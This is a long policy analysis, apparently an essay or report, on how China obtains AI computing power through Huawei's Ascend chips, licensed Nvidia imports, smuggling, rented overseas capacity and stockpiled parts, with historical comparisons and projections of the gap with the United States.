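| Uranium at Oak Ridge | Yes | Fixed for the first bomb | Identical | A better process, owned by the same state |
| German fuel | Largely, until the bombing | Grew with the war | Good from hydrogenation | Crude oil, little changed |
| South African fuel | Yes, for part of demand | Grew slowly | Equivalent | Crude oil, dearer after 1973 |
| American rubber | Yes | Roughly fixed | Good for cars, worse for lorries | Natural rubber, little changed |
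| Soviet chips | Only in part | Grew quickly | About five years behind | Improved continually |
| Chinese AI chips | For scanner time; not yet for memory | Grows quickly | Weaker per chip and per watt | Improves continually |

The uranium, fuel and rubber programmes support the view that a determined state can produce enough of a strategic good despite high costs. In each, engineers had a working process and could build more plants that used it. Each new plant added to the supply for as long as it ran, because a ton of petrol or rubber was as useful at the end of the decade as at the start. Germany came closest to failure, and it was the only one of the four whose needs grew much faster than its production capacity could.

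If the leading chips double in performance, a factory that keeps making the same number of old chips supplies half as much computing power relative to its rivals. The Soviet Union could spend more on each chip, but to keep up it also had to develop a new process every few years, and extra spending shortened that work only slightly.

### The four questions applied to AI chips

China can make up for some missing inputs by spending more money. It can pay for the extra exposures that multipatterning requires, and it has enough scanners to make them. The builders of Y-12 also compensated for a slow process by using more machines. HBM production is closer to the Soviet experience, because CXMT's engineers can raise the low yield only by finding faults one at a time.

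Keeping up with the growth in demand for AI computing is harder. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, more than tripling each year. German synthetic fuel production in 1943 was about 2.6 times the industry's capacity when war broke out in 1939. American rubber output more than quadrupled each year, on average, from 1941 to 1944, so a state can sometimes build that fast. But the rubber programme started from almost nothing and could stop growing once it met national demand. China would have to sustain such a pace with no known end point.

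Lower quality is a partial handicap for Huawei's chips, as it was for substitute rubber. They are weaker and less efficient than Nvidia's, but large numbers of them can still run AI models well. They are least suited to training the largest models, just as substitute rubber performed worst in heavy lorry tyres. Nvidia also releases faster chips almost every year.

The relevant precedent therefore depends on what Beijing wants the chips for. Running an existing model for the armed forces, or for a known number of users, takes a roughly fixed amount of computing power. A state could supply that at high cost, much as South Africa supplied part of its fuel. Building China's first atomic bomb, tested in 1964 after Soviet advisers had left, was a similarly fixed goal. Keeping one developer at the frontier is closer to the Soviet task, although a single developer needs far fewer chips than a whole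 economy. Matching total American computing power would resemble the Soviet task even more.

### Forgotten failures and China's advantages

These five cases are a biased sample, because people remember programmes that worked, or that failed on a grand scale, and forget most of the others. Even the successful programmes contained failures. Bütefisch said the Fischer-Tropsch plant at Lützkendorf had produced little oil during the war. He also said several German works had built units for better aviation petrol and never put them into operation.

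The most instructive comparison is within South Africa, where the state supported Sasol and also built Mossgas, a plant that makes fuel from offshore natural gas and opened in 1993. During construction the planners raised its capacity from 25,000 to 45,000 barrels a day, then found that the pressure in the gas field was too low. Colin McClelland, who spoke for the commercial oil companies, told Knott that Mossgas was "an unmitigated disaster". His members disliked subsidised competitors, but the pressure problem was real. Mossgas had price protection similar to Sasol's, so the state's determination cannot explain why Sasol did so much better.

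A list of famous successes therefore gives no reliable odds for the next attempt, and China has also had failures, such as the abandoned fab in Wuhan. The four questions are more useful because they identify conditions that help or hinder a programme. They are only a guide, since the cases are few and differ in politics and technology.

The comparison with the Soviet Union may also understate China's ability to make chips. Soviet chipmakers had limited access to foreign equipment and served few demanding civilian customers. SMIC is profitable, sells to commercial customers and has bought most of its main machines legally. Huawei's phone sales give it a reason to keep improving its chips even without state pressure. China also makes older kinds of chip in large volumes, so many of its engineers have experience running high-volume fabs.

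SMIC's progress fits both views. Its N+3 process packs transistors slightly more densely than TSMC's N6, which entered production about five years earlier, in 2020. The Soviet Union lagged by roughly as much in the 1980s. But SMIC makes working phone chips at this density, and its customers can buy them in the millions. China can also sustain the effort more easily than South Africa could. Its reported expansion of advanced chipmaking would cost roughly 0.1% of economic output a year, compared with the 3.5% implied by the ANC's figures for fuel.

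These strengths should help China obtain machines, raise yields and pay for its mistakes. They do less to help it keep up with growing demand and Nvidia's improving chips. Chinese fabs are also exposed through trade, since they still import most of their advanced resist from Japan.

During the embargo, South Africa supplemented Sasol's output with foreign crude bought through middlemen. According to the ANC, it paid oil companies a subsidy of $8 a barrel in 1980 to keep supplying it. Where imports were still available at a premium, they often filled the gap faster than building another plant would have.

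## Other ways to obtain AI compute

China can also obtain computing power without making the chips. Its companies can import processors under licence, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Huawei can also finish chips from foreign parts it bought before export controls tightened, but it has almost used them up. Renting is probably the largest of these sources and may provide more computing power than the chips Huawei makes in a year. Licensed imports could have been nearly as large, but the Chinese government has let in only a small part of what the US government allowed.

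For comparison, China may have about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reaches this number with two independent estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the work that Chinese models do. The second estimate adds a training cluster of about 128,000 H100-equivalents to the chips that serve users, for a total of 558,000 in use, and assumes that only 20% of all the chips are working at any time. At 40%, China would have 1.4 million. ChinaTalk claims only order-of-magnitude accuracy.

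### Licensed imports

Imports used to give China more computing power than its own fabs did. In 2024, China legally received about one million Nvidia processors, according to Blablová and Rahman, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. Most of the imports were weakened models such as the H20. If all were H20s, they had the computing power of about 150,000 H100s, roughly twice that of the 910Bs. The true ratio was probably higher, since some were faster H800s.

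The US government has changed its terms several times since then. It began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. That December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales to China may not exceed half the quantity Nvidia ships to American customers for domestic use, or reduce the production capacity available to those customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they must be imported for the test, and the government collects a 25% tariff on them.

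Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. A tariff on the full amount would have brought the American government $600 million. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip, the sales equal 60,000 to 96,000 H200s, though the total may include other Hopper models. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that she gave no reason and that Nvidia left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

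Beijing had already kept most of the chips out of the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries arrived in August, and that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. The later figures in the table come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which cites unnamed sources.

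| Stage | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| McGuire's scenario for 2026 | 3 million |
| American licences, for ten buyers with up to 100,000 each | up to 1 million |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 |
| Approvals that Beijing was considering in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Delivered to several large internet companies | about 10,000 each |

McGuire's scenario would have given China 3.4 times the computing power expected from Huawei in 2026. The American licences alone would have allowed slightly more than Huawei's output. Deliveries to the mainland were probably less than a tenth of Huawei's output. Estimates based on what Washington might permit were far too high because they did not account for China refusing the chips.

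The chips in Hong Kong could still change this. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the chips should already have cleared those controls. If their owners leave them there, the Chinese government can let them into the mainland at any time and gain as much computing power as Huawei produces in eight months.

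But the reported 600,000 H200s are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At the same assumed prices, they would cost $15 billion to $24 billion, six to ten times the quarter's licensed revenue. Nvidia may have sold many of them earlier or may still own some, or the sources' number may be too high.

Chinese companies have also turned to Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that needs no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million at about $11,400 each, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia expects to make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027, and one source said customers might get only 5% to 10% of what they ordered. Deliveries are due to begin in early 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent Order Over $35 Bln Of Nvidia Chips* (2026).

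The American limit for an unlicensed workstation card equals about 0.3 H100-equivalents. If the three companies received 150,000 to 300,000 cards, they would gain at most 45,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents. The companies want the cards mainly for running models. The cards would add little to training because Nvidia did not design them for large clusters.

### Smuggling

Analysts can't count smuggled chips directly, so they infer the number from court cases, traders' claims and unexplained trade flows, each of which reveals only part of the traffic. Blablová and Rahman think smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips. The Center for a New American Security estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

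In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that is 4,000 to 6,400 chips, enough for a research cluster but a small fraction of what a frontier developer needs.

A newer method is to look for traces of the hardware in the finished models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of leading Chinese open-weight models. The researchers found numerical patterns suggesting that developers had trained the models on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. This is useful evidence that Chinese developers had access to the chips, but it does not show how many. The developers could also have rented them abroad, which would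 not involve smuggling.

Prices suggest that smugglers cannot meet demand. An eight-card H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China in late October, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of CNA's sources. A plentiful illegal supply would have kept the price from rising so much.

Enforcement is also tightening along the usual routes. Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Inspectors can compare the two figures to detect missing chips. If a site imported 10,000 chips but draws only enough power for 2,000, the rest may be elsewhere.

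### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies seemed able to legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. An American rule of October 2023 restricted exports of advanced chips to any company based in China, wherever it wanted to install them, but did not expressly cover renting time on someone else's chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of American AI chips, and how data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

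The amount of compute China rents is uncertain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to the computing power China owns. If China owned all 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate, 60% would add 1.7 million. But that estimate is based on the work that models do, so it probably includes rented chips. In that case, China would own about 1.75 million and rent about 1 million. Either rental figure is more than Huawei was expected to make in 2026.

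The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new American rule on renting might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $20,000 per H100-equivalent, that is roughly 2.2 million to 3.1 million H100-equivalents. Some of these chips would have served other customers, so the forecast is an upper limit on Chinese demand, but it still suggests that renting was growing quickly.

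The rule is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. It took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The same applies if an existing data centre later takes on such customers.

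Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. Regulators calculate this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. It applies to the combined use of all Chinese customers of a data centre, and operators must add together any sites linked to share work. To rent 100,000 H100s without a licence, Chinese companies would have to spread them over more than 130 unconnected sites. They could run models that way but could hardly train a large one.

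Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, which probably helps ByteDance keep some of its foreign capacity.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a separate licence requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates.

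Officials will review licence applications case by case, so the effect of this restriction depends on how many they approve, though some press accounts call it a ban. The bureau's authority is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously told companies that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed them. It now says its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, a claim that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

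The licence requirement also appears not to cover an American data centre that buys its chips in the United States, because it applies to exports and to transfers in foreign countries. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

### Dies and memory from before the controls

Huawei's stock of foreign parts consisted of dies from TSMC and imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC made about 2.9 million Ascend dies for an intermediary, reportedly the Chinese designer Sophgo, before it stopped filling the orders in late 2024. Chinese buyers rushed to import HBM before American controls took effect that December, and an unconfirmed estimate puts the amount at about 13 million stacks.

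An Ascend 910C needs two dies and eight memory stacks, so the dies would be enough for 1.45 million 910Cs and the memory for 1.6 million. If packaging losses were 20%, the dies would provide about 930,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

The memory will probably run out first. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile during 2026. The 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's forecast would take about 4.3 million memory stacks, some of them smuggled, so Huawei must have used most of the original 13 million before 2026.

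No public source gives a reliable date for when Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies runs out, because SMIC makes the same type of die and outsiders cannot tell how many from each company Huawei has used. The 910Cs in Epoch AI's forecast would need about 1.1 million dies, so the TSMC stock could have lasted into 2026 but probably not far beyond it.

Any dies left over will lose most of their value once the foreign memory is gone. They do not fit the newer Ascend 950, which has smaller dies. Huawei could package them with Chinese HBM, but a 910C provides about 0.1 H100-equivalents per HBM stack, while the 96 GB version of the 950DT provides 0.125. As long as memory is scarce, Huawei gets more computing power by using its Chinese HBM in the newer chip.

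China would find it hard to repeat the TSMC orders. Chip fabs and packaging companies outside China must already presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer is approved or authorised. The November rule leaves designers who are neither with fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

### The routes compared

An Ascend 950DT costs more than $37,000 and counts as about half an H100, so domestic computing power costs about $74,000 per H100-equivalent. At 6 million yuan, the H200 server costs $112,500 per card, including the rest of the server, up from $37,500 a year earlier. A Chinese university's October purchasing record lists H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $66,000, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). CNA's source said a Blackwell server costs over 20 million yuan. If it holds eight chips, each 2.3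 times as fast as an H100, that is about $165,000 per H100-equivalent. The rental price in the table assumes $2.50 an hour.

| Route | Quantity | Price per H100-equivalent | Reliability | Exposure to policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Ascend chips | 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 | about $74,000 | Depends on memory supply | Controls on tools, resist or memory can reduce output |
| Licensed H200s | Tens of thousands delivered, 600,000 in Hong Kong | $37,500 to $112,500 | Shipments stopped in November 2026 | Either government can block them |
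| Smuggled chips | Tens or hundreds of thousands a year | up to $165,000 | Irregular | Enforcement raises the price |
| Chips rented abroad | 1 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents | about $22,000 a year | Good until November 2026 | Washington can end access within months |
| Stockpiled parts | About 930,000 H100-equivalents in total | Already paid | Nearly exhausted | Low |

Domestic chips are therefore not clearly more expensive than imports at the prices Chinese buyers now face. They cost about twice as much as H200s did in late 2025, but much of the H200's current price is due to scarcity, for which Beijing is partly responsible.

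### Why a state might still pay more

The usual reason for building local computing power is security of supply. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* argues that China does not have to match Nvidia, but needs enough local computing power to keep its AI work going if foreign supply becomes harder to get. Foreign supply did become harder to get in November, when Washington restricted renting AI compute and Nvidia stopped its licensed shipments within a few days of each other.

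Unlike imported oil, imported chips are not used up at once. An H200 in a Chinese data centre would keep working for years after an embargo, although China could not import more and repairs would be harder. Rented chips are much less secure because the owner can end access immediately. A government worried about supply should therefore prefer domestic chips to rented ones, but it has less reason to refuse imports that it can keep.

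A better reason to favour domestic production is that SMIC's yields and Huawei's software improve with practice, and imports help neither. A large state can also bear the extra cost. Buying one million H100-equivalents as Ascend chips would cost about $37 billion more than buying them as H200s at last year's price, or roughly 0.2% of China's annual economic output. Part of that would be profit for Huawei and its suppliers, so the country would lose less than the full amount.

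Domestic chips can also improve China's bargaining position, because an American threat to withhold processors matters less if China can make its own. In November, China's position was still mixed. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, and a suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire. Yet the economist Alicia García Herrero, quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thought Beijing badly needed to prevent further controls and should hold off on new rare earth restrictions. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip curbs and changing politics in Washington to test the two leaders' détente.

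### Whether imports weaken demand for Chinese chips

None of these reasons explains why China should not use both domestic chips and H200s. The argument against using both is that imports take customers from Chinese chipmakers. A developer that can buy H200s will write its software for Nvidia chips, and Huawei loses both the sale and the experience of fixing that customer's problems. American supporters of exports make the same argument in favor of selling to China. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, said in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology.

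The argument that imports threaten Chinese chipmakers is weak while Chinese chips are scarce. Huawei says it cannot meet domestic demand, so an imported H200 mostly gives computing power to someone who would otherwise have gone without. Huawei would still sell everything it makes, perhaps at a lower price, and the state could make up the difference. Imports would become a greater threat if Chinese memory output rose enough to leave Huawei with unsold chips. They affect software sooner, because developers who keep using Nvidia's tools will find it harder to switch later.

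Beijing's reported policy is a compromise between these concerns. Officials told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. This reserves the larger and more predictable market for domestic chips and allows imports for training, where Ascends perform worst. It also slows the build-up of computing power. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, Beijing is keeping out more than twice the computing power of Huawei's planned 520,000-chip cluster.

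## Whether the gap with the United States widens if China stays near 5 nm

Huawei's output of AI computing power will probably fall as a share of Nvidia's until about 2028, even if Huawei makes more chips every year. That share could recover somewhat by 2030 if Chinese memory makers expand as fast as they hope. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm-class process this decade, but poor transistor density explains only part of the gap. A state that wants to equip a single developer can make up for some of the shortfall by giving that developer most of its chips.

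### Lag, ratio and absolute amounts

Analysts measure the gap as a lag in years, a ratio of yearly output, or the computing power one developer can use, and these measures can move in different directions. Suppose American output doubles every year and Chinese output follows the same path three years later.

| Year | American output | Chinese output | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 7 |
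| 1 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 14 |
| 2 | 32 | 4 | 12.5% | 28 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 56 |

The lag and the ratio stay the same while the difference grows eightfold. But Chinese output also grows eightfold, which may be enough for any purpose that needs a fixed amount. In general, if output multiplies by g each year and the lag is L years, then

ratio = g^(−L)

The same lag leaves China further behind when output grows faster. If output tripled every year, a three-year lag would leave China with 3.7% of American output.

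Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, Huawei's 2026 share of just under 4% puts its output about four and a half years behind Nvidia's, and a share of 1% would put it more than six years behind. Huawei's individual chips are only three to four years behind, but its total output lags further because it also makes far fewer of them.

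The lag also depends on the product. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier. Notebookcheck compares the processor cores in Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone chip launched in 2025, to an Arm design from 2021.

### Projections of Huawei's share

In his high case, McGuire projects that the AI chips Huawei makes will have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even as Huawei's production rises from 800,000 chips to 2 million and then 4 million. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its computing power falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%. He assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and will make 50% more in each of the next two years. He also assumes that each new Nvidia model accounts for 20% of production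 in its first year and 80% in its second.

In the high case, Huawei's chip count rises fivefold in two years, while Nvidia's slightly more than doubles. Huawei still falls further behind because Nvidia's chips become several times faster, whereas the Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C it replaces.

McGuire considered his high case very aggressive, but Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did make 800,000 Ascends in 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million, halfway between his two cases. That would give Huawei a share of under 4%, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

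Epoch AI's 2028 figure of about 1% covers only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while the 2026 figure also includes chips with foreign or slower memory, so the two are not directly comparable. Huawei's share from chips with Chinese HBM alone would be about 0.5% in 2026, so the gap narrows by this measure. Huawei can also exceed 1% in 2028 if it keeps using slower memory in some chips or smuggles more HBM.

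In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. That would be 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but Nvidia has no reason to stop growing in 2028. If its output kept rising 2.1-fold a year, it would reach about 430 million in 2030, and Huawei's output would be 3% to 4% of that. If Nvidia's growth slowed to 50% a year, the share would be 5% to 8%. So even if everything goes well for Chinese memory makers, Huawei might do no more than double its present share.

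Neither company accounts for its whole country's output. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei produces about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power, so the Chinese total for 2026 would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia uses about 52% of the world's HBM, and much of the rest goes to other American designers such as Google, Amazon and AMD. If all the other HBM went into chips with as much computing power per gigabyte as Nvidia's, those chips and Nvidia's would together provide about 44 million H100-equivalents. China's total would be 2.5% of that, which is lower than Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's. Many of the chips in the larger total go to customers outside the United States, so this still doesn't quite compare the two countries.

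China has a much larger share of the chips already in use, because it has imported and rented many of them. ChinaTalk's rough estimate for China, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, would be nearly a fifth of the 15 million that existed worldwide in January 2026. That share will fall if American controls cut off foreign supply and China has to rely on its own output.

### Density, package size and memory

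Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, use TSMC's N3P process, which fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. SMIC's N+3 fits about half as many. N+4 should increase SMIC's density by about 20%, and N+5 would follow. TSMC plans to introduce A16, a 1.6 nm-class process, by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class process in 2029. Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to remain roughly double SMIC's as both companies introduce these processes. The density of a single layer therefore gives Nvidia a lasting lead but does not explain why that lead would grow.

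Larger packages explain more of the growth. TSMC's largest package in 2026 covers 5.5 times the area that a scanner can print in one exposure, and the company plans to reach 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. Nvidia can use the space for more logic and memory. Huawei plans to double the speed of its processors with each generation, which would make the 970 four times as fast as the 950. N+4 provides a factor of only 1.2 toward that gain, so unless the circuits improve, each 970 would need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon as a 950. As with the 960, China would get little more computing power from each wafer.

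Comparisons of single chips can exaggerate or hide changes in total output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, up from about 7 times in 2026. McGuire puts the ratio at 17 for the second half of 2027. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950, but Huawei has since brought the first Ascend 960 forward to early 2027. If the 960 is twice as fast as the 950, as planned, the gap will be about ninefold once Huawei can make the 960 in quantity.

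Until recently, the speed gap between individual chips was shrinking. Blablová and Rahman found that Western chips were about ten times as fast as Chinese ones in 2018 but only three times as fast in mid-2025. They compared speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves out Nvidia's large gains in 4-bit arithmetic. China also owed some of its progress to TSMC. One of the fastest Chinese designs, Biren's BR100, never went on sale because export controls cut off its supply of TSMC wafers, and many of Huawei's 910Cs contained TSMC dies. The trend is therefore weak evidence of what China can do with SMIC alone.

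The gap depends partly on how much memory is available and how much computing power a designer pairs with each gigabyte. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's advantage over Huawei if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
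| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

As Chinese memory production grows, weak processors become a larger part of Huawei's problem. The 2028 estimates are uncertain, partly because the reported memory of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra ranges from 192 GB to 1 TB per chip.

The total memory bandwidth (the speed at which chips can read data) of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The gap is smaller than in arithmetic performance because memory speeds have improved more slowly, so being a few years behind makes less difference. This mainly helps Huawei run models rather than train them.

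### Stacking logic dies

Huawei hopes to get past the density limit with LogicFolding, which splits each block of a chip between two dies. The dies are joined by hybrid bonding, in which copper pads on one connect directly to pads on the other. A 4 cm² chip can have more than a million such connections, up from about 12,000, according to the engineer B.W. Yang, quoted by techsoda in *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Signals that would otherwise cross the die on long wires take a short vertical path, so the chip can run faster or at a lower voltage.

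Huawei introduced its first processor of this kind, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, reports that a laboratory cut one open and found most of the computing circuits on a die that appears to use N+3, with the cache and external connections on an N+2 die below it. About 80,000 vertical connections bring in power and signals and take up about 8% of the lower die's usable area.

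Huawei claims that the chip's performance cores use 41% less power and that its peak clock speed is 13% higher. Epoch AI points out that the chip can't have both gains at once, because Huawei measured the power saving at 0.9 volts and the higher speed at 1.1. Huawei also claims that density rose by about 54%, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026) gives the same final density but an increase of only 28%, so the two percentages must be based on different densities for the previous chip.

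Huawei gets such a high density by counting the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Techsoda reports that SemiAnalysis objects to this method because it would give AMD's stacked MI450X 460 million transistors per square millimetre, more than Huawei's target of 400 million for 2031. The dies in the new Kirin each measure about 121 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*. Dividing the transistor count by the area of both dies gives about 119 million per square millimetre, fewer than the 155 million Huawei claims for the older, flat chip.

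LogicFolding therefore improves each chip but uses more wafers. In The Indian Express' *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*, Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, admitted that advanced capacity is very limited and that phone chips and Ascends have to share it.

Large AI dies make the problem worse. If Huawei bonds whole wafers, some working dies will be bonded to defective ones. At a defect density of 0.14 per cm², 57% of 400 mm² dies work, but only 33% of two-die stacks do. Two bonded wafers would then provide 93 working dies in working stacks, compared with 163 if Huawei kept the dies separate. Stacking would have to make each die about 75% faster to compensate. Heat is also an obstacle, since an AI processor draws hundreds of watts, while a phone chip draws perhaps 10.

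Huawei could avoid much of the yield loss by testing the dies first and bonding only good ones. Yang says strict export controls cover the machines for this, while Epoch AI lists them as uncontrolled. Sales by the leading supplier, Besi, fit Epoch AI's view better. Chinese customers accounted for 45% of them in the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with roughly 27% in the first six months of that year, though those sales include other equipment.

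LogicFolding seems to have helped Huawei in phones. IT之家 cites an estimate by the broker Bernstein that Huawei's chips are now about three years behind Apple's, down from four in the previous generation. But Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation will reportedly stack dies made on A16 in 2028, which would give it more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre by Huawei's way of counting, nearly four times as many as an unstacked N+4 chip. Stacking will therefore probably widen the gap in AI chips before it helps Huawei narrow it.

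### Larger systems and better software

Connecting more chips can help developers use more of Huawei's output, but it does not increase that output. In McGuire's high case, Huawei could build about 600 SuperPoDs of 8,192 chips each by the end of 2027, which would take nearly all the Ascend 950s it had made. Nvidia would build almost 300,000 of its much smaller rack systems in the same period. Nvidia also plans larger systems, with 576 chips in 2028 and perhaps 1,152 in the Feynman generation.

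Outsiders can't tell how well the largest SuperPoDs will train models. Huawei has not published their bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a system can send data to the other. Published results from real workloads are also too few to show whether software can keep most traffic local, as the design requires.

Better software could make a bigger difference. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia system generated nearly five times as much text with one program for running models as with another. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to improve the software for Huawei's Ascend chips, and each fault they find helps Huawei correct its tools. If Huawei doubled the useful work its chips do while Nvidia's software did not improve, Huawei's 4% share would be equivalent to about 8%. But Nvidia's software improves in the same way, and Nvidia has more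 customers.

### A Chinese EUV machine

A domestic EUV scanner would let SMIC print denser chips, but probably not in large numbers before the 2030s. In *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Jacobs summarises a Reuters report that engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. The team, which includes former ASML employees, built it using parts from older machines. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

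Earlier reports gave more optimistic timelines. Harithas's paper for CSIS mentions a Huawei plan to make 5 nm chips with EUV in 2026 and reach volume production in 2027. The prototype's mirrors are a particular weakness. The Changchun Institute of Optics, which leads the work on them, has put EUV light through a working optical system but still trails Zeiss in accuracy and consistency.

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a prototype EUV light source. According to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, the company says that 90% of the components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years. The light source is only one part of a scanner, and its reported performance is far below what a chipmaker needs. The experts Jo cites suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade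 Washington that its export controls are pointless.

Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China could demonstrate an EUV machine once but is unlikely to have one for mass production within a decade. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, he explains that a fab also needs masks, resists and protective films, and that ASML and its suppliers took decades to make these work together. ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with EUV around 2019. Chinese engineers can copy some of the solutions, and if they needed half that time, a prototype completed in 2025 would lead to volume production in 2031 or 2032.

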